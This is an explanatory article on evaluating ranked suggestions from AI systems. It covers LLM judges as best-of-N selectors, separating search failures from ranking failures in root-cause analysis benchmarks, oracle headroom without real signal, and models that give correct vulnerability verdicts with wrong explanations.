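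A grader can seem accurate and still be a poor selector. In Hariri and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen correct response had a higher grade than a randomly chosen incorrect one 87% of the time. Most such pairs come from different questions, but a selector has to compare responses to the same question. A grader that gives every response to an easy question a high grade and every response to a hard one a low grade would do well at comparing responses across questions but be useless for choosing among responses to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four responses whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

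When there is little to gain, a selector can do more harm than good. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) examined 594 sets of five answers to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In 520 of the sets, all five answers were the same. A perfect selector would have chosen the correct answer in 18 more sets than a rule of always taking the first answer. One language model used as a selector chose correctly in 5 of those 18, but in 15 other sets it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

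### Whether the search or the ranking failed

A ranked list can fail because the system never considered the correct candidate or because it ranked that candidate too low. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues distinguish these failures in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026), a study of systems that trace a fault to one of many sensors or services. Their Retrieval@K is the share of faults whose true cause enters a pool of K candidates. Rerank@k is the share of those faults for which the system then ranks the true cause in the first k places. The top-k success rate is the product of the two.

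Suppose two systems each have a top-k success rate of 30% on the same 100 faults. The first has the true cause in its pool for 40 faults and ranks it in the top k for 30 of them (0.40 × 0.75). The second has it in the pool for 95 faults and also ranks it in the top k for 30 (0.95 × 0.316). Perfect ranking would raise the second system to 95% but the first to only 40%, so the first mainly needs a better search.

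Muhammad and colleagues applied this split to three industrial tests and three tests on online services built from many small programs, called microservices. The simplest search takes the 15 candidates whose readings rise furthest above normal. A second search divides the 15 places among candidates with the largest rises, those that changed earliest, and those that switched state, such as a pump turning off. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then ranks the candidates from the second search using a short record of each one's readings.

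| Test | Faults | Cause in pool, largest rise | Cause in pool, three signals | Ranked first if in the pool | Ranked first overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, water distribution | 14 | 64% | 64% | 52% | 33.3% |
| SWaT, water treatment | 36 | 53% | 67% | 32% | 21.3% |
| HVAC, heating and cooling | 48 | 35% | 63% | 24% | 15.3% |
| Online Boutique, microservices | 125 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 87.5% |
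| Sock Shop, microservices | 125 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 87.2% |
| Train Ticket, microservices | 125 | 98% | 91% | 72% | 65.3% |

The simple search works on the microservices because the experimenters planted faults, such as an overloaded processor, that push the faulty service's own readings far above normal. In a water plant or a building, a stuck valve may give a steady reading while the levels and temperatures it controls drift. In 43 of the 53 industrial faults that the simple search missed, the cause's own signal hadn't risen. A method tested only on microservices can therefore look much better at finding causes than it would be in a factory.

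Most of the search improvement on HVAC comes from arbitrary tie-breaking. Many sensors first changed at the same moment, and the program kept them in alphabetical order. With the first two signals, the pool included the cause for 65% of faults in that order, but only 31% when tied sensors were ordered by size of change.

To test ranking by itself, the study put the true cause into every pool of 15 and gave the same pools to nine other methods. It also tried giving the language model a short document describing how the system works. The table shows how often each ranked the cause first:

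| Test | Best of nine other methods | Language model | Language model with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | 30.8% | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| SWaT | 20.0% | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| HVAC | 18.8% | 18.8% | 32.6% |
| Online Boutique | 78.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Sock Shop | 85.6% | 85.9% | 92.8% |
| Train Ticket | 56.0% | 68.8% | 74.1% |

Even when the cause was guaranteed to be among the candidates, the model ranked it first for fewer than half of the industrial faults. Finding the cause and ranking it first are separate problems in these systems, and both are hard.

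The SWaT results show how top-k success can hide an improvement. In the complete system, the document lowered the share of causes ranked first from 21.3% to 14.8%, but when the cause was guaranteed to be present, the document raised the share from 22.9% to 26.7%. The benefit came from 11 faults whose cause the search had missed. When the cause was added to the pool, the model ranked it first in 6 of 33 runs with the document and in none without it. In the complete system, those faults count as failures however the model ranks the suggestions. The harm is less certain. On the 24 faults whose cause the search had found, the document reduced first places from 23 to 16 out of 72 in one set of runs, but only from 24 to 22 in another.

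One weakness of the guaranteed-cause test is that the study added missing causes at random positions in the prompt. On HVAC, without the document, the model ranked the added cause first in 5 of 27 runs when it was among the first five candidates shown, and in none of 27 when it was further down. Counting those five hits as misses would lower the model's score to 15.3%, below the best of the other methods. The industrial tests are also small. On WADI, the complete system's 12-point lead over the best other method amounts to fewer than two faults.

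The split between search failures and ranking failures also depends on the pool size. If a method scores every sensor and the pool includes all of them, almost every failure is a ranking failure. If the pool includes only the top 15, a cause ranked 16th counts as a search failure, even though the ranking is the same. The two shares are therefore hard to interpret unless a study states the pool size.

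### What a good checker could extract

Top-k success is still useful despite the selection gap. A checker can only choose from the candidates a system suggests, so top-k success is the upper limit on what even a good checker could achieve. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* uses this limit to decide what to improve. A large gap between one attempt and oracle selection, with low recovery, suggests improving the selector. When recovery is already high, further progress has to come from better candidates.

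In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), an agent using the model Qwen3.7-Plus investigated faults in online services. With its most accurate set of structured tools, it named the wrong root cause in 16.4% of cases. Across the study's experiments, the agent had considered the true cause in 84–95% of the runs that ended with the wrong one, so searching more widely would have helped few of them. The paper suggests tools that look for evidence against a suspected cause.

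However, a high oracle score isn't evidence that the candidates contain useful information. *Oracle headroom without signal* (2026) makes this point about estimating heart rate from thermal video. Suppose the true rate is 100 beats per minute and a program guesses at random between 40 and 160. One guess is wrong by 30 beats on average. If a perfect selector picks the closest of five guesses, the average error falls to 10, and with 19 guesses it falls to 3, although none of the guesses uses the video. A real selector would still be wrong by 30 on average, because nothing in the guesses indicates which is closest. For a list of code lines, the equivalent baseline is the chance level.

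### The right answer with the wrong explanation

People without an automatic check often rely on the model's explanation to decide whether a suggestion is right, but that explanation can be wrong even when the suggestion is correct. In runs where the Qwen3.7-Plus agent found the right root cause, it named the failure type correctly only 55.7% of the time with one set of tools and 45.9% with another. Processor load and delays tend to rise whatever the fault is, so they are poor clues to its type. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes a related problem in cloud systems, where agents named the right component and cause without collecting the evidence needed to support their answer.

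Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured wrong explanations in security reports. They gave ten models 114 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities, along with the patched versions, and asked whether each was vulnerable and why. Across two prompts, 2,394 of the 4,560 answers had the correct verdict. GPT-5 compared the explanations in those answers with the known causes and judged that 725 (30.3%) didn't match. A manual check of 400 of its judgments found errors in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If those rates hold for all the correct verdicts, the true mismatch rate is about 28.6%.

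In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but named a call to `sprintf` as the cause. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice. A developer who trusted the report would probably have changed the harmless `sprintf` call and left the flaw in place.

The 30.3% doesn't carry over to ranked lists, because these were yes-or-no questions. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right. The models got 52.5%, so many of their correct verdicts were probably lucky. A hit in the top five of a 500-line program is much harder to get by luck. Scoring by line would also have caught the `sprintf` error at k = 1, since the model blamed the wrong line. Newer systems also do better. Lu and colleagues report an F1 score that counts a vulnerability as found only if the explanation is right.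 The strongest of the ten models scored between about 29% and 50%, while in a separate exploratory test the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 78.5% and 81.4%.

How much a wrong explanation matters depends on how a suggestion is chosen. An automated repair tool relies on tests and can ignore the explanation, so top-k success is still a fair upper limit on how often it succeeds. A reviewer with no test for the flaw must judge each line by the reasons given. If the reasons for line 11 are wrong, the reviewer may reject the correct line, or accept it and make the wrong change. The list counts as a success in both cases.
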